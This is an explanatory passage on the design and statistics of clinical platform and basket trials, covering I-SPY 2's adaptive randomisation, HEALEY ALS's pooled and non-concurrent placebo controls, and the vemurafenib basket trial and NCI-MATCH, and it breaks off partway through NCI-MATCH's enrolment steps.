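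In the real trial, the response rate could take any value, and the control rate was uncertain too. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) gives the simplest version of such an update. Two numbers, a and b, describe the starting belief, and y responses among n patients change them to a + y and b + n − y. So a and b work like counts of responses and failures in earlier, imaginary patients. I-SPY 2 used a more elaborate model that estimated all eight subtypes together, so results in one subtype also influenced the estimates for others.

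### The first two reports

Veliparib with carboplatin was the first treatment to graduate. Veliparib blocks an enzyme that repairs DNA, and carboplatin is a chemotherapy drug. Only women with HER2-negative tumours could receive the combination, and the analysis compared 72 who did with 44 controls. The other report compared 115 women who took neratinib, which blocks HER2 and related proteins, with 78 controls. Among women with HER2-positive tumours, the controls received trastuzumab (Herceptin), the standard HER2 drug at the time, and the others took neratinib instead.

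| Treatment and signature | Estimated complete response, treatment against control | Probability of beating control | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veliparib–carboplatin, triple-negative | 51% against 26% | 99% | 88% |
| Veliparib–carboplatin, HER2-negative and hormone-positive | 14% against 19% | 28% | 8% |
| Neratinib, HER2-positive and hormone-negative | 56% against 33% | 95% | 79% |
| Neratinib, all HER2-positive | 39% against 23% | 95% | 73% |
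| Neratinib, all tumours | 33% against 23% | 93% | 48% |
| Neratinib, HER2-negative and hormone-positive | 14% against 16% | 42% | 14% |

Neratinib graduated in HER2-positive, hormone-negative tumours when its forecast crossed the 85% threshold, while some women were still waiting for surgery. The forecast fell to 79% when their results came in. Park and colleagues had expected this to happen sometimes and had set the threshold high to allow for it. Some decline can be expected with any rule of this kind, because a forecast rechecked every month is most likely to cross the threshold in a month when the results happen to be good.

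These decisions were based on small numbers of patients. Only 39 women with triple-negative tumours took veliparib and carboplatin, and they were compared with 21 controls. In the signature where neratinib succeeded, the 95% interval for the control group's response rate runs from 11% to 54%.

The forecast also excluded side effects, which a safety board reviewed every month. Severe diarrhoea affected 38% of women on neratinib and 4% of controls. During the paclitaxel phase, 71% of women on veliparib and carboplatin had a severe shortage of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, compared with 2% of controls.

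### How good were the forecasts?

I-SPY 2 tested veliparib and carboplatin together, and Rugo and colleagues acknowledged that the design could not separate their effects. Lajos Pusztai, invited to comment on the results at a breast cancer conference, warned in *Value of veliparib uncertain in triple-negative disease* that veliparib's own contribution was still unknown. There was already reason to think carboplatin might explain the benefit, because adding it to treatment for triple-negative tumours had raised the complete response rate from 37% to 53% in one other trial and from 41% to 54% in another.

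A phase 3 trial, BrighTNess, then tested carboplatin with and without veliparib. It enrolled 634 women with triple-negative tumours, according to *Advances and perspectives of PARP inhibitors*, and gave them chemotherapy alone, with carboplatin, or with both drugs. *Expanding the Use of PARP Inhibitors as Monotherapy and in Combination* reports complete responses in 53% of women who got both drugs and 58% of those who got carboplatin without veliparib. Veliparib did not delay relapse or death either (hazard ratio 1.12, 95% confidence interval 0.72–1.72). Adding both drugs did beat chemotherapy alone, so the forecast was right about that comparison. It could not have shown that veliparib was unnecessary, because I-SPY 2 had no arm that received carboplatin without veliparib.

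The immunotherapy pembrolizumab is the clearest success. *Recent advances in neoadjuvant therapy for breast cancer* reports that it graduated from I-SPY 2 and that a phase 3 trial, KEYNOTE-522, later confirmed its benefit in triple-negative breast cancer.

The forecast for neratinib was out of date before anyone could test it. It assumed a phase 3 trial against the same control treatment, but by 2016 standard care for HER2-positive tumours included a second HER2 drug, pertuzumab, so Park and colleagues had to plan a different trial. Neratinib did win approval for another use, based on a trial that compared a year of neratinib with placebo in women who had finished trastuzumab.

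Berry counts nine graduates among the 23 treatments, and four of the nine have since received marketing approval for early breast cancer. If all nine had entered the imagined trial with an 85% chance of success, we would expect seven or eight to succeed. The lower number of approvals doesn't show that the forecasts were too optimistic, because companies may drop a drug for commercial reasons, standard care changes, and regulators consider survival and side effects as well as complete responses. The published record supports the forecasts for two treatments in triple-negative disease but doesn't show how accurate the forecasts are in general.

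### Admitting a new drug

A drug could enter the trial once there was enough evidence on its mechanism, dose and toxicity. The organisers then wrote an amendment to the master protocol, and all the drugs shared one Investigational New Drug application. Each drug had a "chaperone", an investigator responsible for taking it through the trial. Companies had to accept a standard contract, and the organisers told them early that its terms were not negotiable.

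Esserman and her co-authors argue for this arrangement in a passage that Lee and colleagues quote, writing that "Amendments to already-approved protocols are faster and more efficient" because reviewers need not go through all the study procedures again. Esserman and van't Veer say that opening an arm generally took less than six months from first contact with a company, compared with the median of 30 months in STAMPEDE and two other British platform trials.

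The six-month figure comes from the trial's own leaders, who don't publish the dates for each drug. It is the time needed to get the fastest-recruiting hospitals ready, and the leaders credit the non-negotiable contracts as well as the amendments. In STAMPEDE, which also added drugs by amendment, supply and contracts took much longer than the approvals. The non-negotiable contracts may therefore explain more of I-SPY 2's speed than the amendments do.

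The organisers still had to settle some matters separately for each drug. They kept the veliparib and carboplatin arm closed to women with HER2-positive tumours because nobody had safety data on combining those two drugs with trastuzumab. In January 2012, nearly two years after the first patients joined the neratinib arm, they amended the protocol again to give women on neratinib a drug to prevent diarrhoea. Women also signed two consent forms, one before screening and one after learning their assigned treatment, so the first form didn't have to explain every drug.

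### The dispute over changing the odds

The idea behind response-adaptive randomisation is older than the modern randomised trial. In 1933 W. R. Thompson proposed setting the next patient's chance of getting a treatment equal to the current probability that it is the better one, so that fewer people would be "sacrificed to the inferior treatment". Berry calculates how much an adaptive rule could gain in theory when nothing is known about two treatments, so that each success rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If doctors ignore the results as they arrive, treatment succeeds in half the patients on average. The best possible rule raises this to 65% over 100 patients, and knowing the better treatment from the start would give 67%. I-SPY 2 used a simpler rule than the optimal one, partly because doctors, regulators and companies wanted some randomisation.

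Lee and colleagues report that such rules have been controversial, partly because of weaknesses in some algorithms and partly because of time trends. Suppose a drug has no effect, and the complete response rate in both arms is 20% in the first year and 40% in the second, because later patients have more treatable tumours. The trial assigns 20 women to control each year, and 20 to the drug in the first year and, after some lucky early results, 60 in the second. On average, 28 of the 80 women on the drug respond (35%), compared with 12 of the 40 on control (30%). The drug seems to help only because a larger share of its patients joined in the second year.

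Comparing the arms within each year removes this bias. Assigning a fixed share of patients to control, as in I-SPY 2, also helps, but the example does this and is still biased. Park and colleagues describe a model that adjusts for the three tumour tests, and they do not list date of enrolment. Berry says that the trial did adjust for time trends when it used control patients from earlier periods. Lee and colleagues say that statisticians still need to find out how well these methods handle time trends in platform trials.

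Changing the odds can also make a comparison less precise. The algorithm assigned neratinib more often to women with HER2-positive tumours, who made up 57% of the neratinib arm and 28% of the control arm. Among these women, 65 received neratinib and 22 were controls. By the two-arm formula, the variance of the comparison between them is about a third larger than if the same 87 women had been split equally. The model recovers some of the lost precision by using results from other subtypes.

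In reply, Berry points to the benefit for the women in the trial. Complete responses occurred in 37% of the neratinib arm and 20% of the control arm. He estimates that the neratinib figure would have been 27% if the computer had assigned the drug evenly across tumour types, and he credits adaptive randomisation with the other ten points. This probably overstates the benefit, because some tumours respond better to any treatment. In the control arm, the estimated response rate was 31% for hormone-negative tumours and 16% for hormone-positive ones. An arm that receives more of the responsive tumours will have a higher average even if its drug does nothing, and the other arms will receive fewer of them. A fairer calculation would compare each woman's chance of responding with the chance she would have had if the odds of assignment had been fixed.

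The ethics are also disputed. The Belmont Report, the standard American statement of research ethics, separates research, which aims at general knowledge, from treatment, which aims to help a particular patient. Berry considers this distinction outdated and argues that a participant's outcome matters as much as that of a patient who falls ill after the trial. He says critics have called his use of Thompson's method unethical, which he finds ironic because Thompson meant it to protect patients. His argument is strongest for rare diseases, where trial participants may be a large share of everyone who will ever need the drug. Breast cancer is common, so the harm to future patients from a slower or less certain answer could outweigh the benefit to participants.

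The trial's definition of a false positive was also lenient. Berry counted a graduation as an error only if the drug would benefit nobody in the signature, so a drug that helped one subtype could graduate in a broader group without being counted as an error. This definition is easier to defend in phase 2, where an error usually leads to a wasted phase 3 trial, than in a trial meant to support approval. The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which Ji summarises, covers trials meant to support approval. It allows Bayesian success criteria but expects companies to show in advance, often by simulation, how the design performs under a range of assumptions.

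### I-SPY 2.2

Seven of the first 11 treatments to finish I-SPY 2 graduated, but only two more had done so by the end of the trial. One likely reason is that the new immunotherapies had raised the standard for later drugs, as Esserman and van't Veer had anticipated. Some women were also doing so well that it was more useful to ask how much chemotherapy they could avoid.

In 2022 the organisers replaced the trial with I-SPY 2.2, which Berry calls "a very different trial" and did not support. In *I-SPY 2.2*, an article for DIA Global Forum, Esserman, DeMichele and colleagues explain that they wanted to start with targeted drugs and leave out standard chemotherapy for women who didn't need it. They aimed for more than 90% of women with each tumour type to be alive without distant relapse after three years.

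I-SPY 2 changed the next patient's odds of being assigned each treatment, while I-SPY 2.2 can also change the treatment of a woman already in the trial. *Datopotamab-deruxtecan plus durvalumab in early-stage breast cancer* (2024) describes three blocks of treatment. Each woman first receives a randomly assigned experimental treatment. If her tumour seems to have gone, she can have surgery early. Otherwise she moves on to chemotherapy chosen for her tumour type and, if necessary, to a third block. The statisticians therefore have to evaluate both the new drug by itself and the whole sequence that begins with it.

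A result from June 2026 shows that those two evaluations can differ. The experimental block combined rilvegostomig, an immunotherapy, with trastuzumab deruxtecan, an antibody that carries chemotherapy to tumour cells. Targeted Oncology (2026) reports estimated complete response rates of up to 53% in HER2-negative tumours that a test had classed as immune-positive, but 3% to 8% in immune-negative ones. CancerNetwork (2026) reports that results over the full sequence were comparable with standard approaches. The benefit was that some women could skip the later chemotherapy. MLO's *Precision breast cancer trial shows improved treatment by tumor subtype* reported in 2024 that an earlier combination, datopotamab deruxtecan with durvalumab, had produced complete responses in half of 106 women.

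A drug needs more than good response rates to move on. Georgetown Lombardi's *Preoperative Dual Immunotherapy Combination Shows Promising Activity* (July 2026) reported that a pair of immunotherapies tested on the I-SPY platform had shown encouraging activity alongside chemotherapy. The researchers will not take that regimen further because the two drugs together were too toxic.

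## HEALEY ALS: sharing placebo patients between drugs tested at different times

The HEALEY ALS Platform Trial tests drugs for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Half of patients die within two to three years of their first symptoms. Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston runs the trial with a national network of ALS clinics. Each drug has its own small placebo group, and the statisticians pool these groups, so someone taking a dummy version of one drug also serves as a control for the others. It is therefore important to decide which placebo patients each drug may be compared with, especially once the trial has been running for years.

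### One master protocol and an appendix for each drug

The FDA cleared the trial in January 2020, according to *Recent advances in understanding amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and emerging therapies*, and the first patients joined that summer. The master protocol sets the common entry rules. For the first drugs, patients could join if their ALS had lasted no more than three years and they had at least half the expected lung capacity. The protocol's sixth version, Massachusetts General Hospital's *HEALEY ALS Platform Trial Protocol* (2024), is 82 pages long and allows for ending either a single drug's study or the whole trial.

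The organisers call each drug's study a regimen and write an appendix for it. Paganoni, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy and Safety of Zilucoplan in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, report on zilucoplan, a daily injection that blocks part of the immune system. This regimen's appendix set a final visit about 40 days after the last dose, and patients also needed two meningitis vaccines. The second drug, verdiperstat, was taken by mouth twice a day. Andrews, Paganoni and colleagues (2025), in *Verdiperstat in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, report that its regimen excluded people taking certain other medicines but did not require vaccines.

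*Clinical trials in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* describes a two-step assignment. A computer first assigns each patient to a regimen, then to that regimen's drug or matching placebo in a 3:1 ratio. The organisers planned for 160 people per regimen, with 120 on the drug and 40 on placebo. When three regimens run together and pool their placebo patients, 480 people provide three comparisons of 120 against 120. Three separate trials with groups of that size would need 720 people. The pooled placebo group is somewhat smaller than the square-root rule recommends, but each patient has only a one-in-four chance of receiving placebo.

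Pooling the placebo patients made the estimate of zilucoplan's effect more precise. The analysis compared 122 people on the drug with 164 on placebo, 40 of whom came from zilucoplan's own regimen. The main functional measure was a score for everyday abilities such as speaking, walking and breathing. The estimated difference in this score between drug and placebo after 24 weeks had a standard error of 0.63 points with the pooled placebo group, compared with 1.01 points with only the 40 from zilucoplan's own regimen.

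Pooling assumes that the placebo groups are interchangeable, but some patients inject their placebo and others swallow it. Andrews and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using placebo patients from the oral regimens only, and again using only verdiperstat's placebo group, and reached the same conclusion both times. The main statistical model also allows for differences between the regimens' placebo groups.

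Patients can also drop out between the two steps. Of the 174 people screened for the zilucoplan regimen, 12 never reached the second randomisation, compared with three of the 170 assigned to verdiperstat. If the people who leave one regimen differ from those who leave another, the pooled placebo group no longer matches either drug group. The FDA raises this concern about trials that seek separate consent for each drug only after assigning people to its substudy, and advises getting all consent beforehand. Losses this small could have only a limited effect.

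### Seven drugs without a success

None of the first seven drugs met its primary endpoint. The table gives the three regimens where the size of the pooled placebo group is clearest. The disease rate ratio combines decline in function with survival, and a ratio below 1 means slower progression on the drug.

| Drug | People on the drug | Placebo, own regimen | Placebo, other regimens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
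| Zilucoplan | 122 | 40 | 124 | Disease rate ratio 1.08 (95% credible interval 0.87–1.31) |
| Verdiperstat | 126 | 41 | 81 | Disease rate ratio 0.98 (0.77–1.24) |
| Fosigotifator | 155 on the main dose, 79 on a higher one | 76 | 50 | Missed its main goal |

The fosigotifator numbers come from Massachusetts General Hospital's *Sean M. Healey & AMG Center Announces Update in ALS Platform Trial* (2025). Shapiro, in *DNL343, fosigotifator fail HEALEY platform trial's main goal in ALS*, reports that another drug, DNL343, also missed the trial's main goal. The higher dose of fosigotifator was associated with slower loss of muscle strength, but this finding was exploratory.

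The trial runs an interim analysis every 12 weeks and stops a regimen if there is less than a 5% chance that its drug slows the disease by at least 10%. The trial stopped zilucoplan under this rule at the fourth analysis, in February 2022. By then all 162 participants had joined and 115 had finished. Stopping avoided 29 visits in the placebo-controlled part and 250 in the follow-on study, where everyone could take the drug. It also brought the results forward by about five months. Interim analyses save less when a trial recruits quickly, because most patients have already joined by the time there is enough data for a decision.

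The makers of two of the unsuccessful drugs, pridopidine and CNM-Au8 (a suspension of gold nanocrystals), were moving towards phase 3 trials, according to Horak's *Results published for first 4 drugs in HEALEY trial*. CNM-Au8 had affected a blood marker of nerve damage, according to pharmaphorum's *Four more drugs in keenly watched ALS trial miss the mark*. Practical Neurology's *CNM-Au8 Did Not Slow ALS Progression in HEALEY ALS Platform Trial* (2026) concludes that the findings do not support a meaningful benefit at the doses tested.

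The evidence for pridopidine comes from patients with early, fast-progressing disease. In a subgroup defined in advance, *Pridopidine, a Potent and Selective Therapeutic Sigma-1 Receptor (S1R) Agonist* reports a difference of 3.2 points on the functional score, with a p-value of 0.07. The clearer results came from a subgroup that researchers defined after the trial. Those results are weak evidence because some subgroup will usually look good by chance.

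The seventh drug, trehalose, also failed, and its maker disputes the data for a reason that comes up below.

In 2026 the platform moved on to NUZ-001, its regimen I. It enrolled 250 people in less than five months, the fastest enrolment in the trial's history, according to Mass General Brigham's *The Sean M. Healey & AMG Center for ALS Announces Completion* (2026). *Neurizon reaches new HEALEY ALS trial milestone* (Pinching, 2026) reported in November that the first participant had finished the placebo-controlled phase. That phase now lasts 36 weeks, up from 24 for the first drugs, so the earlier placebo patients cannot provide controlled data for the last 12 weeks. The organisers have in any case "retired" the placebo data from the first four regimens and planned to release them to other researchers, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *Four regimens fail endpoints simultaneously in HEALEY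 ALS trial*.

### Why a control group ages

A platform that has run for five years has data from many placebo patients, and using those data to test a new drug would mean giving fewer new people a placebo. The problem, as with response-adaptive randomisation, is that outcomes can change over time.

Suppose 50% of patients recover under usual care in the first year of a trial and 60% in the second. A drug with no effect enters the trial at the start of the second year, so 60% of the patients taking it recover. If the statisticians compare these patients with equal numbers of controls from both years, the control rate is 55%, and the drug seems to raise the recovery rate by five percentage points.

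A larger trial makes this worse. With 200 people on the drug and 200 controls from each year, the chance of a false positive is about 22%, on a test meant to limit it to 2.5%. With 1,000 in each group it is about 75%, because more data reduce the random error but not the five-point bias. If recovery rates had fallen instead, the same comparison could hide the benefit of a good drug.

*On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* lists several causes of such time trends: changes in standard care, the mix of patients, and the season, as well as external shocks such as a pandemic. The FDA adds that the first people to join a trial may have been ill for longer than those who join later. A new trial draws on everyone who already has the disease, and later it relies more on newly diagnosed patients.

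Statisticians therefore distinguish between concurrent controls, who enrolled while the drug in question was also being assigned, and non-concurrent controls, who enrolled at other times. There are three main ways to handle non-concurrent controls. The table applies them to the example above, with 200 people per arm per year. Two of its rows assume that another treatment, drug A, ran through both years. The last column shows how many second-year controls would give about the same precision.

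| How the analysis uses first-year controls | Estimated control rate in year two | Apparent benefit of a useless drug | Equivalent number of second-year controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 60% | None | 200 |
| Pools them without adjustment | 55% | 5 points | 400 |
| Adjusts for the year, and drug A's patients had the same trend | 60% | None | 267 |
| Adjusts for the year, but drug A's patients had no trend | 57.5% | 2.5 points | 267 |
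| Counts each as a tenth of a patient | 59.1% | 0.9 points | 220 |

### Using only concurrent controls

Leaving out the earlier placebo patients avoids any assumption about how outcomes changed over time. Any trend affects the drug and control groups alike, because people who joined over the same period were randomly assigned to one or the other. But the control group is smaller, which can be a serious problem if the disease is rare or the drug's recruitment period is short.

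A placebo patient who joined at the right time may still have had no chance of getting the drug, because of one of the drug's own exclusions, such as poor kidney function, or because their hospital didn't offer it. The FDA therefore prefers "concurrently eligible" controls, meaning people who met the drug's entry criteria and could have been assigned to it but were assigned to control instead.

*Evolving Longitudinal Patient Histories and Re-Enrollment in Master Protocol Trials* (Wan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines this population as everyone with a nonzero chance of being assigned to each of the two treatments. The definition uses eligibility because the mix of people who actually enter a substudy depends on the odds of assignment. In SIMPLIFY, a cystic fibrosis trial, people who qualified for both substudies were assigned between them at 1:1 odds until January 2022 and at 3:1 odds afterward.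 The change altered the mix of patients in each substudy, though the same kinds of people remained eligible.

By this standard, the HEALEY reports use the word "concurrent" rather loosely. They describe the other regimens as enrolling concurrently with the drug, but two regimens can overlap even if some placebo patients in one had no chance of entering the other.

### Adjusting for calendar period

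The second method keeps the older controls and uses another drug to estimate how much outcomes changed over time. Kim May Lee and James Wason examined it in their 2020 paper, *Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials*. Statisticians divide the trial into periods, starting a new one whenever a drug enters or leaves, and fit a regression with a separate term for each period.

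Krotka, Posch and Bofill Roig (2025), in *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, show what this does when drug A runs through both periods and drug B joins in the second. Write C₁ and C₂ for the average results on control in the two periods, and A₁ and A₂ for those on drug A. The estimated control result for the second period is

(1 − w) × C₂ + w × (C₁ + A₂ − A₁)

The second bracket is the old control result plus the change seen in drug A's patients. If recovery on drug A rose from 65% to 75%, the old control rate of 50% becomes 60%, which is correct. The weight w depends on the numbers of people in the four groups:

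w = (1/n_C2) / (1/n_C1 + 1/n_C2 + 1/n_A1 + 1/n_A2)

With equal groups, w is a quarter. The adjusted figure combines three independent averages, so it has three times the variance of C₂ and gets a third of the weight C₂ gets. This is why 200 old controls add only as much precision as about 67 new ones in the table. Even unlimited first-period patients could not add more precision than n_A2 extra controls, because the estimate still depends on A₂. If drug A left before drug B arrived, there are no A₂ patients to measure the change between periods, so the old controls don't affect the estimate.

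The method is unbiased if the trend is the same in every arm and additive on the model's scale. If usual care instead improved between the two years by adopting something that works the same way as drug A, control patients would benefit but recovery on drug A would stay at 65%. The model would detect no trend to correct for, and half of the original bias would remain.

Scale matters too, because a model that uses the wrong one will adjust by the wrong amount. If control recovery rises from 50% to 60%, the same rise in percentage points takes a drug with 80% recovery to 90%, but the same proportional rise in the odds takes it to about 86%. The FDA cites Lee and Wason when it warns that old controls can bias the results even after an attempt to adjust for trends.

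Krotka and colleagues show that interim analyses can cause a further bias, even when there is no time trend. Suppose the committee checks drug A for futility just as drug B joins. Drug A is more likely to pass if the first-period controls happened to do badly. If it passes, the model includes those controls in its comparison with drug B, which then looks better than it is. If drug A stops, which is more likely when the controls did well, the model leaves them out, so their good results can't balance the bad ones. Stopping drug A early for success makes drug B look worse than it is.

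The effect is modest in a typical case, where each arm has 150 people in each period and drug A is useless but has an even chance of passing the futility rule. By their formula, drug B's estimated benefit is then too high by 0.023 standard deviations of a patient's outcome whenever drug A continues. That would raise the chance of a false positive from 2.5% to about 3.7%. To correct this, they estimate the bias and subtract it. In 100,000 simulated trials per scenario, the best version of this correction brought the false-positive rate back to 2.5%, within simulation error, and still gave more power than using concurrent controls alone. But they studied only two drugs, and with more drugs and more interim analyses there may be no formula for the correction.

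HEALEY would face this problem if it used old placebo patients in this way, since it checks every regimen for futility every 12 weeks.

### Discounting older patients

Bayesian methods can include old controls but give them less weight. In the simplest version, statisticians choose the weight in advance. Counting each first-year control as a tenth of a patient turns 100 recoveries among 200 people into 10 among 20. Adding the second year's 120 recoveries among 200 gives 130 out of 220, or 59.1%. The bias is small, but the 200 old patients add only as much information as 20 new ones.

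More elaborate methods use the data to determine how much to discount earlier control results. Krotka and colleagues describe two. The meta-analytic-predictive approach uses the earlier periods to form a starting estimate of the current control rate, and makes that estimate less certain if results have varied a lot between periods. The Bayesian Time Machine, whose developers include I-SPY 2's statistician Donald Berry, divides time into short intervals and smooths the control results across them.

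Both methods need the past to be a fair guide to the present. Smoothing works well for gradual drift but badly for a sudden jump, such as when hospitals adopt a new treatment. The discount is difficult to learn from the variation between periods when there are only two or three. Moderate trends are especially hard to detect. With 200 controls in each year, the difference between the two recovery rates has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a real shift of that size would look like chance. The model would then keep most of the old controls when it should discount them.

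### The exceptions the FDA allows

The FDA points out that sharing a control arm greatly reduces the number of patients needed, even if each drug is compared only with concurrently eligible controls. It accepts that companies may be able to justify using other controls in "rare circumstances", such as early exploratory trials or trials in rare diseases where it would be hard to recruit enough people. In those cases, a more precise answer may be worth some risk of bias.

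A company that wants an exception in a trial meant to support approval has to explain why concurrent controls are not enough, how likely it is that outcomes have changed over time, how many old controls it wants to use and how long before the drug joined the trial they enrolled. It also has to plan a second analysis that uses only concurrent controls or gives them more weight. The agency wants to agree on all this before the trial starts. Otherwise a company could wait for the results and ask to add old controls only if those patients had done badly, which would make its drug look better.

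The statisticians in a platform trial have to decide how to use data from earlier placebo patients before anyone knows which drugs will join. The earlier records may also lack information needed for a later drug. If that drug's part of the trial excludes people with poor kidney function and nobody tested the earlier placebo patients' kidneys, the statisticians can't tell which of those patients would have qualified.

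### When the control treatment changes

When a drug in a platform trial succeeds, the existing control group can also become out of date. Suppose 50% of patients recover under usual care and 60% on drug A, which then becomes the new control treatment. Drug B, still in the trial, also has a true recovery rate of 60%. It is ten points better than control among patients who joined before the change, and no better among those who joined afterwards. Both comparisons are randomised and concurrent, and both are correct. If half the patients joined before the change, pooling everybody gives a benefit of five points, which is not drug B's benefit over either usual care or drug A.

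The organisers may also have to change what the trial tests. Showing that drug B beats drug A is harder than showing that it beats the old usual care, and halving the expected difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. The organisers could instead run a non-inferiority comparison, which tests whether drug B is worse than drug A by more than a margin set in advance. Or they could give everyone drug A as background treatment and test whether adding drug B helps, though the result would depend on how the two drugs work together. Because so much of the design can change, the FDA asks companies to get its agreement before changing the control arm or the background treatment.

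They must then decide whether to keep the data from patients who joined before the change. Krotka and colleagues cite work by Greenstreet and co-authors showing that this choice can substantially alter the trial's power and its chance of a false positive. STAMPEDE updated its standard care five times.

HEALEY has not yet found a drug good enough to change its control treatment, but the treatments available outside the trial have changed. The verdiperstat regimen finished before the FDA approved Relyvrio (sodium phenylbutyrate and taurursodiol), and none of its participants took the drug, but some people in the trehalose regimen did. BioSpace's *HEALEY ALS Trial Serves Up More Disappointment as Denali, AbbVie/Calico Fail* reports that trehalose's maker, Seelos, disagreed with the hospital about the data, particularly over this use of Relyvrio. The hospital sued Seelos for about $2 million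 in allegedly unpaid bills.

Randomisation should have spread Relyvrio users evenly between the trehalose group and its own placebo group, apart from chance differences. A placebo group from before the approval would contain no Relyvrio users. If Relyvrio slowed the disease, comparing trehalose with those earlier patients would have attributed some of Relyvrio's effect to trehalose.

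## The vemurafenib basket trial and NCI-MATCH: one protocol for many diseases

A basket trial tests one drug in several diseases, whereas STAMPEDE, I-SPY 2 and HEALEY ALS each tested several drugs in one disease. Statisticians have to decide whether data from patients with one disease can help answer a question about patients with another. They faced a similar decision in HEALEY about whether to use data from placebo patients enrolled earlier.

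Doctors usually classify a cancer by the organ where it began, and choose drugs accordingly. Gene sequencing has shown that cancers of different organs can carry the same mutation. If the mutation drives the tumour's growth, a drug that blocks its effect might work in any organ. Testing this one organ at a time is hard, because a mutation common in one cancer can be very rare in others. A basket trial instead recruits patients by mutation and studies all their cancers under one protocol.

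### Vemurafenib outside melanoma

The BRAF protein is part of the MAPK pathway, a chain of signals that makes cells divide. Mutations at a position in the protein called V600 leave the signal permanently on. Vemurafenib blocks the mutant protein, and about half of patients with advanced melanoma (a skin cancer) who have the most common V600 mutation respond to it. *Vemurafenib in Multiple Nonmelanoma Cancers with BRAF V600 Mutations* (Hyman, Puzanov and colleagues, 2015) tested the drug in other cancers. In more than half of the other cancer types known to carry these mutations, fewer than 5% of tumours have one.

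Between April 2012 and June 2014 the investigators enrolled 122 patients at 23 centres. The protocol named six cancers in advance and gave each its own cohort. A seventh cohort took patients with almost any other cancer, and if enough of them had the same disease, the investigators could give that disease its own cohort. They did this twice, for an aggressive thyroid cancer and for a pair of rare disorders of immune cells. Three of the six planned cohorts recruited too few patients to analyse, and the breast cancer cohort had only one.

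The trial had no control group. The investigators counted the patients whose tumours shrank enough to qualify as a response, which for most cancers meant a fall of at least 30% in the combined diameter of the measured tumours. They considered a response rate of 15% after eight weeks to be low and 45% to be high. Each cohort needed 7, 13 or 19 patients, depending on the early results, so that few people would take the drug if it did nothing for their cancer.

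The table gives the best response at any time. The intervals in the two rows without responses follow from the exact binomial formula.

| Cancer | Treatment | Responses | Response rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-small-cell lung cancer | Vemurafenib | 8 of 19 | 42% (20–67%) |
| Erdheim–Chester disease or Langerhans'-cell histiocytosis | Vemurafenib | 6 of 14 | 43% (18–71%) |
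| Anaplastic thyroid cancer | Vemurafenib | 2 of 7 | 29% (4–71%) |
| Bile duct cancer | Vemurafenib | 1 of 8 | 12% (under 1–53%) |
| Multiple myeloma | Vemurafenib | 0 of 5 | 0% (0–52%) |
| Colorectal cancer | Vemurafenib | 0 of 10 | 0% (0–31%) |
| Colorectal cancer | Vemurafenib and cetuximab | 1 of 26 | 4% (under 1–20%) |

In the cohort for other cancers, three of four patients with a rare brain tumour, pleomorphic xanthoastrocytoma, also responded.

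The contrast between lung and colorectal cancer is the most informative result, although the numbers are small. If vemurafenib worked equally well in both, the chance that all eight responses would be among the lung patients would be about 1.8%. Earlier treatment might explain part of the difference in response, since seven of the ten colorectal patients had already received at least three drug therapies, compared with five of the 20 lung patients.

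Later data and other studies make the contrast more convincing. The investigators expanded the lung cohort to 62 patients, and 37% responded, according to *Efficacy of Vemurafenib in Patients With Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer With BRAF V600*. *BRAFV600E-mutant metastatic NSCLC* lists three other small studies that gave colorectal patients a BRAF drug alone. Across the three studies, two of 48 patients responded.

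### Why colorectal tumours resisted

In January 2012, before the first patient joined the trial, *Unresponsiveness of colon cancer to BRAF(V600E) inhibition through feedback activation of EGFR* (Prahallad, Sun and colleagues) proposed an explanation for colon cancer's poor response to vemurafenib. The researchers silenced kinases, enzymes that pass on signals inside a cell, and looked for one whose loss made vemurafenib more effective. The search pointed to EGFR, a receptor on the cell surface that starts growth signals. When vemurafenib blocks BRAF in colon cancer cells, EGFR quickly becomes more active and the cells keep dividing. Melanoma cells have little EGFR, so they can't resist the drug this way.

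The researchers then made melanoma cells produce EGFR, and those cells became resistant to vemurafenib. This strongly supports the explanation, because changing only the suspected cause reproduced the effect.

Ryan Corcoran of Massachusetts General Hospital described a matching result in *Collaboration in Cancer Drug Trials, 2012 Chabner Colloquium*. Drugs of this type shut down the MAPK pathway completely in melanoma but only briefly in colorectal cancer. His group also found that about 10% of colorectal tumours with the mutation had extra copies of the BRAF gene, a second cause of resistance. The effect of blocking the same mutation therefore depends on what else is happening in the cell.

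Hyman and colleagues used this finding during the trial by amending the protocol to add cetuximab, an antibody that blocks EGFR. They tested several dose levels in small groups before treating a larger one. Only one of 26 patients responded, though about half had some tumor shrinkage. Twelve of the 27 patients who took the combination had previously received an EGFR antibody, which may have made success less likely.

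The approach worked better with a different BRAF drug, encorafenib. *BRAFV600E-mutant metastatic NSCLC* gives response rates of 19.5% among 220 colorectal patients who took encorafenib with cetuximab and zero among 18 who took it alone. In February 2026 the FDA gave full approval to encorafenib with cetuximab and chemotherapy for advanced colorectal cancer with the most common V600 mutation, V600E. In the supporting trial, median survival was 30.3 months for patients on this combination and 15.1 months for the control group, according to CancerNetwork's *FDA Grants Traditional Approval to Encorafenib in BRAF-Mutated CRC* (2026). The mutation was a useful target in colorectal cancer, but only with a second drug that the lung patients hadn't needed.

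### NCI-MATCH: many drugs and many mutations

The vemurafenib trial focused on one mutation. In August 2015, the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) and the ECOG-ACRIN research group opened NCI-MATCH, which paired many mutations with many drugs. *Master protocol trials in oncology* notes that reviewers have disagreed about whether NCI-MATCH was an umbrella or a basket trial. Each arm was a small basket trial of one treatment for one kind of genetic change, and the trial as a whole was a platform trial because new arms kept opening.

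O'Dwyer, Gray and colleagues (2023), in *The NCI-MATCH trial*, describe how patients entered:

1. A patient whose cancer had already been through standard treatment had a new biopsy.
2. One of four laboratories, all using the same test, looked for mutations.
3. A computer program compared the results with the list of mutations for each arm, and a team of doctors and scientists reviewed every match.
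4. The patient could then take that arm's drug, unless earlier trials had already shown whether it worked in that type of cancer.

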